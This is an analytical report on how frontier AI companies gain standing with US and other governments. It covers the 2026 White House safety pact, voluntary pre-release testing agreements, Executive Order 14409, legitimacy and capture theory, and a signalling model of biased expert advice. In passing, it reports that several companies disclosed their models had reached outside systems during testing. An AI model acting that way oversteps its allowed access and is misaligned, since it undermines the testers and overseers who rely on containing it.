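# How frontier AI companies gain standing with governments, and what can limit their informal influence

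## What it means for an AI company to have standing with a government

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies sell their models to the public and also take part in public decisions about them. They sign safety pledges, sit on advisory groups, work under public contracts, advise officials in private and let government bodies test models before release.

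On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed a document with President Donald Trump at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Signing the pact gave the companies no new legal power, but it showed that each held a place in the way the United States governs AI. It also helped Trump, who presented the document as proof that an industry divided over safety could still govern itself, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had alarm to address, having recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* records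 that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence in the technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, also signed but called the pact only "a start".

### Standing and its neighbours

Standing is a recognised role that gives a company regular access to public decisions, or a part in making them. The role is recognised when officials acknowledge it, so the company need not argue for access each time. Regularity matters because one meeting gives a company little more than a hearing. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the formal title of the 29 September document as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The document involves some recognition and some regularity, because the president treated the signatories as the parties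 who answer for frontier AI, and they agreed to keep meeting to set safety standards.

A company has standing with some particular body, and a handful of bodies matter most:

- The White House sets the US administration's AI policy, largely through executive orders and meetings with company heads.
- The US testing centre, a Commerce Department body, tests models under voluntary agreements. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and bore the name CAISSI by November 2026.
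- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals-intelligence service. Under an executive order of June 2026 its director determines which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.
- Congress writes federal statutes and can question the agencies that apply them.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government, including for their ability to carry out cyberattacks.
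- The European Commission's AI Office oversees how developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act.

Market power differs from standing with any of these. A company has market power when customers and rivals must accept its terms because they have no good alternative, whatever officials think of the company. Developers of widely used AI models have this kind of power. They write the guardrails that shape what people can say and find out through the models, and Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, points out that they do so without the ordinary forms of public authorisation. The distinction is less clear when governments come to need the product. In 2020 Google and Apple, whose operating systems ran nearly all the world's smartphones, built the interface that developers could use to make Covid-19 contact-tracing apps. Taylor (2021), in *Public Actors Without Public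 Values*, treats this as a public function that the two firms took on independently of government. Their market position allowed them to enter public health, and dealing with health ministries then gave them something close to standing.

Lobbying is an attempt to persuade officials from outside, and a company needs no standing to do it. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal AI framework on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Legislators could ignore both. A White House meeting in August is harder to classify. Officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on a voluntary framework that lets the government review a model for up to 30 days before release, and the companies present agreed to it. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies were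 in the room and that the administration did not plan to publish the text. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies pressed for changes, which would be lobbying, or whether officials needed their agreement before going ahead, which would mean they had standing because they had a part in the decision.

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence turns policy against the public interest and towards the industry's own. The term describes a result, so access alone does not prove it, because a company with a permanent seat may give advice that serves everyone. Capture can also happen without a seat, for example through campaign money. A clear AI case would be a testing rule that the largest developers had asked for, that only they could afford to meet, and that made no model safer. The August framework is a borderline case. According to accounts that reached Nolan, it leaves out open-weight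 models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some smaller developers fear that customers will treat the reviewed models as "government-approved" and turn away from the rest. But the omission also spares companies trying to catch up from a review that the leaders undergo. The text is unpublished and there is no evidence of who asked for what, so there are grounds to suspect capture but not yet to conclude that it occurred.

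Private delegation means giving a public power, such as making or enforcing rules, to a private body. A statute that let a private auditor decide which AI models may be sold would be an example. The Joint Commitment calls for outside auditors but does not delegate public power to them, because their verdicts have no legal effect. Online copyright enforcement is closer to delegation. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) describes how states set heavy penalties for platforms that police their users badly, and the platforms then build automated tools that enforce the law and often over-enforce it. In practice, the platforms' software makes the first decision in most cases, although no legislature has appointed platforms as judges of copyright.

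### Legitimacy as belief and as justification

Even if a company has standing with a government, people can object that it shouldn't. Their objection is about legitimacy, which can mean either that people believe an organization is entitled to its role in public decisions or that its claim to that role is justified. These two meanings come from different scholarly traditions, and a company can be legitimate in one sense but not the other.

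Organisational researchers mostly treat legitimacy as a matter of what people think. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy depends on the audience's self-interest, as when an agency accepts a company's role because the company gives it early access to new models. Moral legitimacy depends on the audience's approval of the company's conduct, such as its willingness to undergo outside audits. A company has cognitive legitimacy when people find its role easy to understand and take it for granted, so nobody thinks to question it. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a later review that Suchman co-wrote, ranks this passive acceptance as more secure than approval based on active evaluation. A food company that has just passed an inspection is in good standing, but the next inspection may go differently. Frontier AI companies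 that submit their models for testing are in the same position.

The political theorist David Beetham argued in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that power is legitimate when people's own beliefs supply a justification for it, which an observer can assess without a poll. He thought the belief account, which he traced to the sociologist Max Weber, was badly mistaken. On that account, power is legitimate when the people involved believe it is. Beetham wrote that this view would ultimately attribute the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 to poor public relations. He illustrated his own view with the British electoral system. Voters kept believing in representation while the voting rules produced parliaments that matched the votes less and less well, so the system's legitimacy weakened before the public complained. Similarly, if people believe that a safety tester should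 owe nothing to the company it tests, and their government relies on testers whom the company pays, that arrangement has a legitimacy deficit even if nobody has noticed yet.

Beetham set three conditions for legitimate power. Power must conform to established rules; beliefs shared by the powerful and the subordinate must justify those rules; and the subordinate must have shown consent through some action, such as voting or entering an agreement. Under the second condition, he asked whether the holders of power have suitable qualities and whether the arrangement serves a general interest. AI companies can make a good case that they have suitable qualities, since few others know the models as well. It is harder for them to show that the arrangement serves a general interest, because they profit from the decisions they advise on, or that there is consent, because the people who live with those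 decisions did not sign any agreement at the White House. A company can reply that voters elected the president who invited it. That reply is stronger for a company's advice to officials than for any rules the companies later set among themselves.

### Results, participation and process

Political scientists who study the European Union divide the question of justification differently. Fritz Scharpf distinguished output legitimacy, which a government earns by solving problems effectively for the people, from input legitimacy, which comes from participation by the people. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued that this pair leaves out what happens between input and output, in the "black box" of governance. She called this "throughput" and judged it by how effective, accountable, transparent and inclusive the process is, and how open it is to consultation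 with interested groups.

For the August framework, the output question is whether a 30-day review catches dangerous models. The input question is whether the public, directly or through elected representatives, had any say over which models count as dangerous. Most of the criticism was about throughput. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill to put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led framework, wanted that oversight in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) went further in a post that Nolan quotes: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." On this view, secrecy also makes the output worse, because nobody outside can find the rulebook's mistakes. The administration could reply that openness might make the output worse too, because a published benchmark for national-security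 risks might show an adversary what the reviewers look for.

These categories fit companies imperfectly. Taylor observes that scholars did not design them for firms that act on the public at scale, and a company has no electorate to give it input legitimacy. Some companies have tried to compensate with their own procedures. Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, one of several such efforts that Cohen and Suzor (2024) discuss in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*. They warn that a company running its own consultation usually keeps control of the agenda and of what happens to the answers. Abiri finds a similar limit in Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. He argues that good procedure can make those decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify Meta's authority to make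 them.

That gap is one reason companies want recognition from governments. State agencies are among the oldest sources of legitimacy that scholars of organisations have studied. Deephouse and colleagues give the example of British Columbia, which decided to grant timber access only to contractors with acceptable safety standards. The minister could then say of a successful bidder that "they are a safe company and they meet our standards". The endorsement let a company into the market and kept others out. Smaller AI developers feared that the August framework would have the same effect.

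Governments also gain legitimacy from AI companies. An official who works with the leading developers can claim to know what the technology does, and that credibility is hard to get elsewhere. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, argue against treating relations between states and AI firms as zero-sum. In their account, firms strengthen states when they comply with regulation or call for oversight, and weaken them when they refuse orders, while states strengthen firms by promoting them as national champions. Beetham argues that entering an agreement with a more powerful party publicly acknowledges that party's position, whatever the signer's motive, and that the powerful party can then show the acknowledgement to people who took no part. When six companies signed on 29 September, they acknowledged the president's authority over frontier AI, although he had passed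 no law to obtain it.

### Formal and informal influence

A company's standing with a government does not settle whether a given piece of influence went through a proper channel. Influence on a public decision is informal when it is exercised outside a procedure that leaves a record outsiders can obtain, lets rivals and the public take part, and allows a court or legislature to review the result.

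The answers often differ from one another, so informality comes in degrees. Trump published the Joint Commitment, so outsiders can read it, though they had no part in the signing. The August framework was less open, since its text stayed private and few companies heard the discussion. Congress also had trouble reviewing it, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for publication partly so that legislators then drafting AI law could see it. Informal influence need not be secret, illegal or harmful, and an official who calls a company's engineer during an emergency may be doing the right thing.

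The quality of a company's advice can be judged separately from how the advice reaches the government. Suppose an agency is writing a rule on how to test whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Its draft gives each model a single attempt and no software tools. One company's engineers know that a real attacker would use tools and try many times, so the draft test will make dangerous models look safe. They tell the agency, and it changes the rule. The company could have given this advice in a public comment on the draft, in a closed meeting, or through an employee on loan to the agency.

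| Route | Record open to outsiders | Rivals and public | Review by court or legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment | The full comment, under the company's name | Can read it and submit their own | Can compare the rule with the comments |
| Closed meeting | At most a date and a list of names | Absent | Can examine the rule, but may not learn what the company said |
| Employee on loan | Internal papers that read as the agency's own | Usually unaware of the advice | Sees the agency's expert judgement, with no outside party to question |

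The final rule and its output legitimacy are the same in all three cases, but the cases differ in who could have found a mistake. The story assumes the advice was correct, which the officials couldn't be sure of when they heard it. After a public comment, a rival might have pointed out that the company sells the tools it proposed, or a university researcher might have offered a better test. In the closed meeting, only the officials could check the advice, though they knew whose interests the speaker represented and could discount it accordingly. That protection is weaker with the employee on loan, because officials hear the advice as a colleague's opinion. An employee inside the agency may also help decide which questions it asks, which someone commenting on a finished draft cannot do.

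Less open routes have advantages. A detailed public comment on how models break into computers could instruct attackers. An engineer on loan to the agency can find and repair a faulty test in an afternoon, while a written comment might wait months for a reader. An agency with few specialists could reasonably prefer the loan. But there is reason for caution because, as Cohen and Suzor argue, the chance to contest a decision guards against error, exclusion and arbitrary judgement, and the prospect of a challenge keeps the people in charge responsive. The value of this protection isn't apparent when a company's advice is correct, but the company will use the same channel for its next piece of advice, which may be wrong or self-serving.

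The agency could keep most of the benefit of the loan and still answer the three questions better. It could publish the employee's memorandum with any dangerous detail removed, name the company that pays her salary, and invite replies before it adopts the rule.

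## Why governments and AI companies come to rely on each other

An agency that borrows an engineer from a company it oversees usually does so because nobody on its staff can do the work. Companies also have needs that only a government can meet. AI companies gain much of their standing with governments through this exchange, which can happen without either side behaving badly.

### What each side lacks

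Governments were short of technical staff long before ChatGPT. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* traces the shortage to reforms of the 1980s and 1990s. Many wealthy countries handed their digital systems to contractors, hoping to save money, and gradually lost the ability to run them. Frontier AI added a shortage of computing power. The same article cites estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4 cost as much as $40 million and that developers were increasing their computing power about fourfold a year. In 2023, companies released 51 major machine-learning models, while universities released 15. A ministry that wants to study a frontier model can rarely build one, so it has to ask a company for access. The company also holds the results of its own tests.

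Legislators are also short of time. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a count of more than 150 federal AI bills in the 2023–2024 Congress. Agencies can write rules under older statutes, but Dickinson writes that American rulemaking has acquired so many procedural steps and legal risks that agencies increasingly issue informal guidance instead. A voluntary agreement with a handful of companies also avoids those steps.

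Companies lack public authority, which is harder to buy. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, call this a democratic gap. Developers decide every day, without public authorisation, which risks to accept and whose data to train on. Only a government can set a minimum standard that binds every developer, or settle who pays when an AI system causes harm. Hadfield and Freedman are promoting a system of licensed private verifiers, but their point about authority doesn't depend on that proposal. They also write that nobody can borrow legitimacy from a government, which seems too strong. The timber contractors whom British Columbia's minister called safe did borrow some legitimacy, and AI developers who submit to official tests can hope for the same.

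Companies also need permits from public authorities to build data centres, which require land, electricity and grid connections. In September 2024 the White House convened OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia to discuss AI infrastructure. Oxford Political Review notes that nobody from civil society or academia attended.

Finally, companies want to influence how strict the rules become. In a Quinnipiac survey that Hadfield and Freedman cite, nearly 70% of American adults said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. That public pressure gives companies a reason to appear already supervised, and Hadfield and Freedman warn that self-regulation can weaken political support for binding law. But the same company may also want a binding minimum for its rivals, so that they can't save money by being less careful.

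A government that spends enough can reduce its dependence on AI companies by hiring specialists and building its own testing body, but a company cannot buy lawful authority. This should favour governments in the long run. However, hiring takes years and a new model may appear within months, so at any given moment officials often need the company more than it needs them.

### How need turns into influence

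Officials often give way to companies they need something from, even though that need doesn't oblige them to. Four theories, all older than the current AI industry, explain why.

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A harmful rule costs each voter too little to be worth studying, while the industry that gains from it can supply a political party with votes and money. The industry usually prefers barriers to new firms over cash subsidies, because subsidies would attract new firms to share them. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, founded in 1938, had not admitted any new trunk airlines by the time Stigler wrote. If the theory applies to AI, leading developers will welcome licences or expensive tests that newcomers can't afford.

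Rules can have this effect even when they do some good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: large firms bear drug-approval requirements more easily than small innovators do, and the costs of the 2010 American banking reforms drove out many smaller banks. Peltzman kept Stigler's insight but dropped the claim that it holds "as a rule". Stigler also "overclaims", according to a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket. His own evidence was mixed. State weight limits for lorries in the early 1930s followed the interests of farmers and railways, but over half the results in his tests of occupational licensing were statistically insignificant.

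Stigler also thought that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. This part of his theory conflicts with the fear, which Dickinson shares, that the biggest technology firms will shape the rules meant to constrain them. Small AI developers may have more influence in Congress than in closed meetings.

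In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described a "privileged position of business" that requires no lobbying. Voters punish governments for a weak economy, and private firms decide whether to invest, so officials avoid policies that might frighten investors. The blog Think in the Morning calls this an indirect veto. Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, sees the same pattern in the dealings between the German state of Brandenburg and Elon Musk, whose company Tesla opened a factory there. By this reasoning, governments counting on data-centre investment will go easy on AI companies without being asked.

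This dependence is mutual and varies from firm to firm, as the political scientist Pepper Culpepper notes in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), discussing research by Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan. Ireland built its economy around American technology companies, and those companies came to need Ireland's tax policies and its support in EU negotiations. Hungary's government courted German carmakers while imposing punishing taxes on foreign banks. An AI company therefore has the kind of power Lindblom described only where a government has tied its growth plans to that company or its industry. Public contracts can make the company and the government more dependent on each other.

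Culpepper's own theory, from his 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, is that business influence depends on whether voters are paying attention. He compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that the rules favoured by the managers of large firms won in all four. *Quiet politics* (2011), Understanding Society's review of the book, explains that few voters followed the issue, so legislators and reporters deferred to managers' expertise, and managers got seats on the committees that wrote the rules. The book's abstract ranks lobbying capacity and this deference above campaign donations, the more commonly suspected source of managers' influence. In 1997 a Dutch committee under a former chief executive issued forty voluntary recommendations on corporate governance, which companies then ignored. Scholars of finance cite the committee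 as a failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper argued that it succeeded for the managers on it, because their defences against takeover survived.

This kind of deference is easy to find in AI policy. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked OpenAI's Sam Altman to "tell us what rules to implement". That September, 13 of the 22 reported guests at a closed Senate meeting on AI regulation were technology chief executives. Culpepper's theory predicts that companies will do best on matters such as test thresholds and the definition of a covered model, and worst on issues that voters follow closely. He measures salience by how much an issue matters to the average voter relative to other issues. The Quinnipiac result doesn't show that AI has become salient in this sense, because people can want more regulation but vote on other issues.

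In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that lobbyists help legislators who already agree with them do more on the issues they both care about. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with allies, which makes little sense if they aim to buy votes or change minds. Legislators lack time and staff, and lobbyists supply analysis, draft amendments and counts of likely votes. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant, because to use it a legislator has to put in effort that she would otherwise spend on other work.

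Suppose one senator wants mandatory cyber testing of AI models and another wants compensation for artists whose work trained them. If a developer's engineers help the first senator draft a workable bill, and nobody with similar resources helps the second, the first bill will move faster. Neither senator has changed her mind or done anything improper, but as Hall and Deardorff put it, "representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised". They accept that public-interest groups can offer the same help, and predict that legislators will welcome it, but business has far more to spend. Hall and Deardorff wrote about Congress, but an agency with a company engineer on loan is in a very similar position.

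The theories lead to different predictions about, for example, a bill in Congress that would require every frontier developer to pay for independent tests before releasing a model. Under Stigler's theory, the largest companies would support the bill if it would burden their rivals more than them. Under Lindblom's, legislators would weaken it before any company contacted them, for fear of losing investment. Culpepper would expect the requirement to survive if voters are watching, while company experts decide what counts as passing. Hall and Deardorff would expect to find company staff in the offices of members who already share the company's view.

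Some of these predictions conflict. If Culpepper is right, publicity should reduce companies' influence, but attentive voters also worry about jobs, which could strengthen Lindblom's veto. In Stigler's theory, parties trade policy for votes and money, but Hall and Deardorff doubt that such trades explain much. One careful study they cite put the price of a legislator's vote on the 1985 farm bill at about $180 in extra contributions, which seems too little to buy a vote. Public statements don't settle these disagreements either, so measuring what companies have actually changed takes other kinds of evidence. Altman asked the Senate for stricter oversight in 2023, as Stigler's theory would predict if OpenAI could meet the rules more easily than its rivals. But Oxford Political Review describes how technology companies have long requested regulation in Congress while fighting it through lobbyists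 and in court.

### Advice from an expert with an interest

Officials consult companies because they expect to learn something. *Strategic Information Transmission*, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), uses a mathematical model to show how much anyone can learn from an adviser who wants a different decision. This report uses a version of the model only as an illustration. Nobody has placed a real AI model on the scale it uses, or estimated how far a real company's wishes differ from a regulator's.

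Suppose a model's true safety, s, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The company knows s and the official doesn't. The official chooses a level of permissiveness, a, and wants it to equal s. The company wants it to equal s + b, where b is the company's bias towards permissiveness. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between a and the level it wanted. The company can send any message without adding to its loss, and the official cannot check it.

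If the company has a small bias, b = 0.05, and the official believes exact numbers, a company whose model stood at 0.60 would report 0.65. Subtracting 0.05 from every report wouldn't help the official, because the company would then add 0.10. Exact reports therefore stop being informative. Rough reports can still be informative, because when the only choices are "unsafe", "middling" and "safe", a company that would like to exaggerate slightly can only exaggerate a lot, and it may prefer to tell the truth.

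The boundaries between the messages follow from one condition. On hearing that s lies in a certain range, the official does best to choose the middle of that range. Now consider a company whose model sits exactly on the cut-point t between two ranges. It must be indifferent between the official's two responses, or companies close to the cut would switch messages. It is indifferent when the level it wants, t + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower range has length L₁ and the upper one L₂, those midpoints are t − L₁/2 and t + L₂/2, so:

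t + b = t + (L₂ − L₁)/4, which gives L₂ = L₁ + 4b.

Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for this version of the model. With b = 0.05, the difference is 0.2. Three ranges of length x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4 must add up to 1, so x is 0.133 and the cut-points fall at 0.133 and 0.467. Four ranges would require 4x + 1.2 = 1, which makes x negative, so the company can credibly send at most three messages.

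| Message | True safety | Official's choice | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.001 |
| "Middling" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 | 0.009 |
| "Safe" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 | 0.024 |

The average squared error within a range of length L is L²/12. Weighting each range by how often it occurs gives an overall average of 0.016. An official with no advice would choose 0.5 every time and have an average squared error of 0.083. Even a biased adviser therefore reduces the average squared error by about four fifths.

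The message "safe" is the least precise of the three. It covers more than half of all models, and an official who hears it treats a model at 0.48 the same as one at 0.98. "Unsafe" covers a range only a quarter as long. The ranges differ because a company at a cut-point leans towards the more favourable message, and it stays honest only if the upper range is long enough that its midpoint is higher than even the company wants. A regulator who applied this lesson would trust an admission of danger more than a reassurance.

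As b rises, the number of credible messages falls. At 0.25, the second range would have to be a full unit longer than the first, which leaves no room for a first range. At that value and above, the company can say nothing credible, and the official's error returns to 0.083. Less informative outcomes are also possible at lower values of b, including one where the official ignores every message. But Crawford and Sobel showed, under further assumptions, that before the company learns s, both sides prefer the outcome with the most messages.

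The company is also worse off when the official can't fully trust it. With three messages, its average loss is about 0.018. If the official could rely on an exact report, the loss would be only 0.0025, because the official's choice would always differ from the company's preferred choice by just 0.05. A company with a moderate bias therefore has a selfish reason to let outsiders check its claims.

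Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people revealed more than the theory predicts, although they still revealed less as their interests diverged from the listener's. The researchers also gave the adviser's role to eight language models, which mostly reported the truth plus their bias, so a listener could easily subtract the bias. The three-message limit applies to advisers who calculate their advantage at every step.

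Hall and Deardorff think this kind of model suits most lobbying poorly, since lobbyists choose allies and have no reason to deceive them. In the model's terms, a company looks for officials for whom b is close to zero. It can give those officials precise advice, but if their aims differ from the public's, more precise advice only helps them pursue the wrong aims more effectively.

### When officials can check the claims

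The main objection to using Crawford and Sobel's model here is that companies can do more than talk, such as showing officials test results or handing over the AI model itself. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with one that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which an adviser can withhold evidence but can't lie.

In Milgrom's argument, staying silent counts against a company. Suppose a company can prove its model's safety score and always prefers more permission to less. If officials treated silent companies as average, at 0.5, every company with a score above 0.5 would publish it. The silent ones would then average 0.25, so every company above 0.25 would publish, and so on. In the end, only the company with the least safe model has nothing to gain by publishing. Officials can therefore assume the worst of any silent company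 and learn the truth without ordering disclosure.

The conditions hold only in part for frontier models. The argument requires companies to prove favorable results, which is hard to do for safety. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can, but a failed attempt may only mean that the test was too weak. Officials must also know that the evidence exists, because a company that never ran a test looks the same to them as one that ran it and hid the result. This gives companies some reason not to test too thoroughly.

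A company may also stay silent for innocent reasons, since published test details may help attackers or rivals. Most of that excuse disappears if the company can disclose the details confidentially to a government body, though the public still can't check anything. The argument is strongest when a capable government tester runs its own experiments on a model it is publicly known to have received, and weakest for a company's private assurance that its safeguards are sound.

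Repeated dealings can keep an adviser honest even when nobody can check the adviser's claims at the time. Hall and Deardorff note that lying can ruin a lobbyist on Capitol Hill, where the same people meet year after year. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies a repeated version of Crawford and Sobel's game. If both sides are patient enough, the official's average squared error can stay below about 0.017, no matter how biased the company is. In a single meeting, the error would be 0.083 for any bias of 0.25 or more. The lower figure is the best that reputation can achieve in such a relationship, and the actual error could be higher.

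The same few frontier AI companies return to the same agencies with each new model. Some of the truth also comes out, as it did in the 2026 disclosures about models reaching outside systems. It is less certain that companies will be patient. A company that fears falling behind may care more about its current release than about its reputation at the next one. A dangerous ability can also go unnoticed long after release, and by the time it is discovered, the official who accepted the company's assurance may have moved to another job.

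## Government testing of models before release

A government that tests a model itself doesn't have to take the developer's word for what the model can do. But no federal statute requires American developers to give the government a model before release, so the US testing centre and its British counterpart have relied on agreements with the companies. These agreements also give the companies standing with both governments, because they cover one model after another.

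### What a testing agreement is

Under a testing agreement, a company voluntarily lets a government body test its models, often before release. Officials also examine products through licensing, certification and inspection. These arrangements differ in who can require the examination and what happens after a bad result.

| Arrangement | Who can insist on it | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
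| Licence | The state: nobody may sell the product without permission | The product stays off the market |
| Certificate | Often nobody, though buyers may demand one | The seller can't display the mark |
| Inspection | An official with a legal power to enter or to demand records | The official can order repairs or seek a penalty |
| Testing agreement | Nobody, if the company declines | The company hears the result and decides what to do |

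Unlike a medicines regulator, which can refuse to license a new drug if it is unconvinced, a government tester working under an agreement can only try to persuade the company. In return, the tester may get help that would be hard to compel, including access to versions of a model that the company would never sell.

### From handover to release

The US testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. A test begins when a developer gives the centre access to a model. According to NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need these versions because when a model refuses to write an attack program, they learn that the safeguard worked once, but not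 what the model could do for someone who got around it. They also need the version that customers will use, to find out whether its safeguards hold.

The centre's staff lead the tests, and specialists from other agencies may take part. Those agencies also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the centre convenes. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use knowledge of weapons or foreign hacking that they couldn't share with a company.

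After the tests, the testers tell the company what they found. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that, under the agreements of August 2024, the centre planned to work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic. Other agencies also learn the results, so they can prepare defences before a model spreads. The public has no right to the results, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the 2024 agreements made no provision for public transparency about the tests.

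The tester cannot stop a release in this process. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. If testing finds a problem, the company can delay the model, fix it or release it anyway.

### The US agreements, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, on 29 August 2024. Each memorandum of understanding gave the centre access to the company's major new models before and after public release. President Biden's administration had set up the centre less than a year earlier, after his 2023 executive order on AI. NIST presented the memoranda as building on that order and on developers' voluntary promises to the White House.

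The Trump administration kept the centre but changed its purpose. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and to evaluate foreign AI systems as well as American ones. The centre also became the industry's main point of contact in the government.

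Lutnick also gave the centre the duty of representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, which fits awkwardly with testing. Its staff look for dangers in companies' models and also defend those companies against foreign rules. An official can do both honestly, but a published finding that an American model is dangerous would help a foreign regulator who wanted stricter rules. The centre was later renamed, and NIST's page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists this duty.

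On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The Congressional Research Service had noted that the 2024 memoranda covered only two developers, a gap that the new agreements partly closed.

In the same announcement, the centre reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. This is good evidence that companies hand over their models, but much weaker evidence that the testing makes models safer. The announcement covers tests before and after release but doesn't give the number of each, or how often a company changed a model because of the findings. NIST wrote that the agreements were "driving voluntary product improvements" but gave no example.

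Companies that take part get free advice from people with access to classified knowledge, and an early warning if officials are worried. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies also cooperate because they want to be in the government's "good graces", according to someone familiar with the later White House discussions quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

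### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which moved the most sensitive testing towards the security agencies. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The order mentions NIST, the testing centre's parent, only as one of the offices these agencies must consult.

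The agencies also set the threshold that the NSA's director uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. The testing centre could still examine such a model under its own agreements.

Trump told the agencies to work with developers to design a voluntary framework for covered models. A developer could ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The order allows the government up to 30 days of access before the release to those partners, though many news reports count the 30 days back from the public release. If a company planned to give a model to several banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 October,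 the government could have it from 2 August, about 60 days before the public.

The wording also sets a maximum but no minimum, so a company that offered three days would still be within the terms. An earlier draft would have had developers share models at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 20 May. The lobbying firm BGR understood the draft as allowing up to 90 days, and reported in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The final figure lies between the two, which could have resulted from successful lobbying or from government officials deciding for themselves that 90 days was too long.

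Trump stated in the order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company whose secrets leaked during a review would have to sue under some other law.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold for covered status may face a review, but it may also gain new customers. In the same order, Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

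### The framework that the White House kept private

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework. During that time they showed a draft to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which gave feedback, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A later Axios article, *Scoop* (2026), reported on 9 September that industry had returned the draft with proposed edits. At least some companies had therefore pressed for changes before officials presented the final text at the August meeting. It remains unknown which changes they wanted and which they got.

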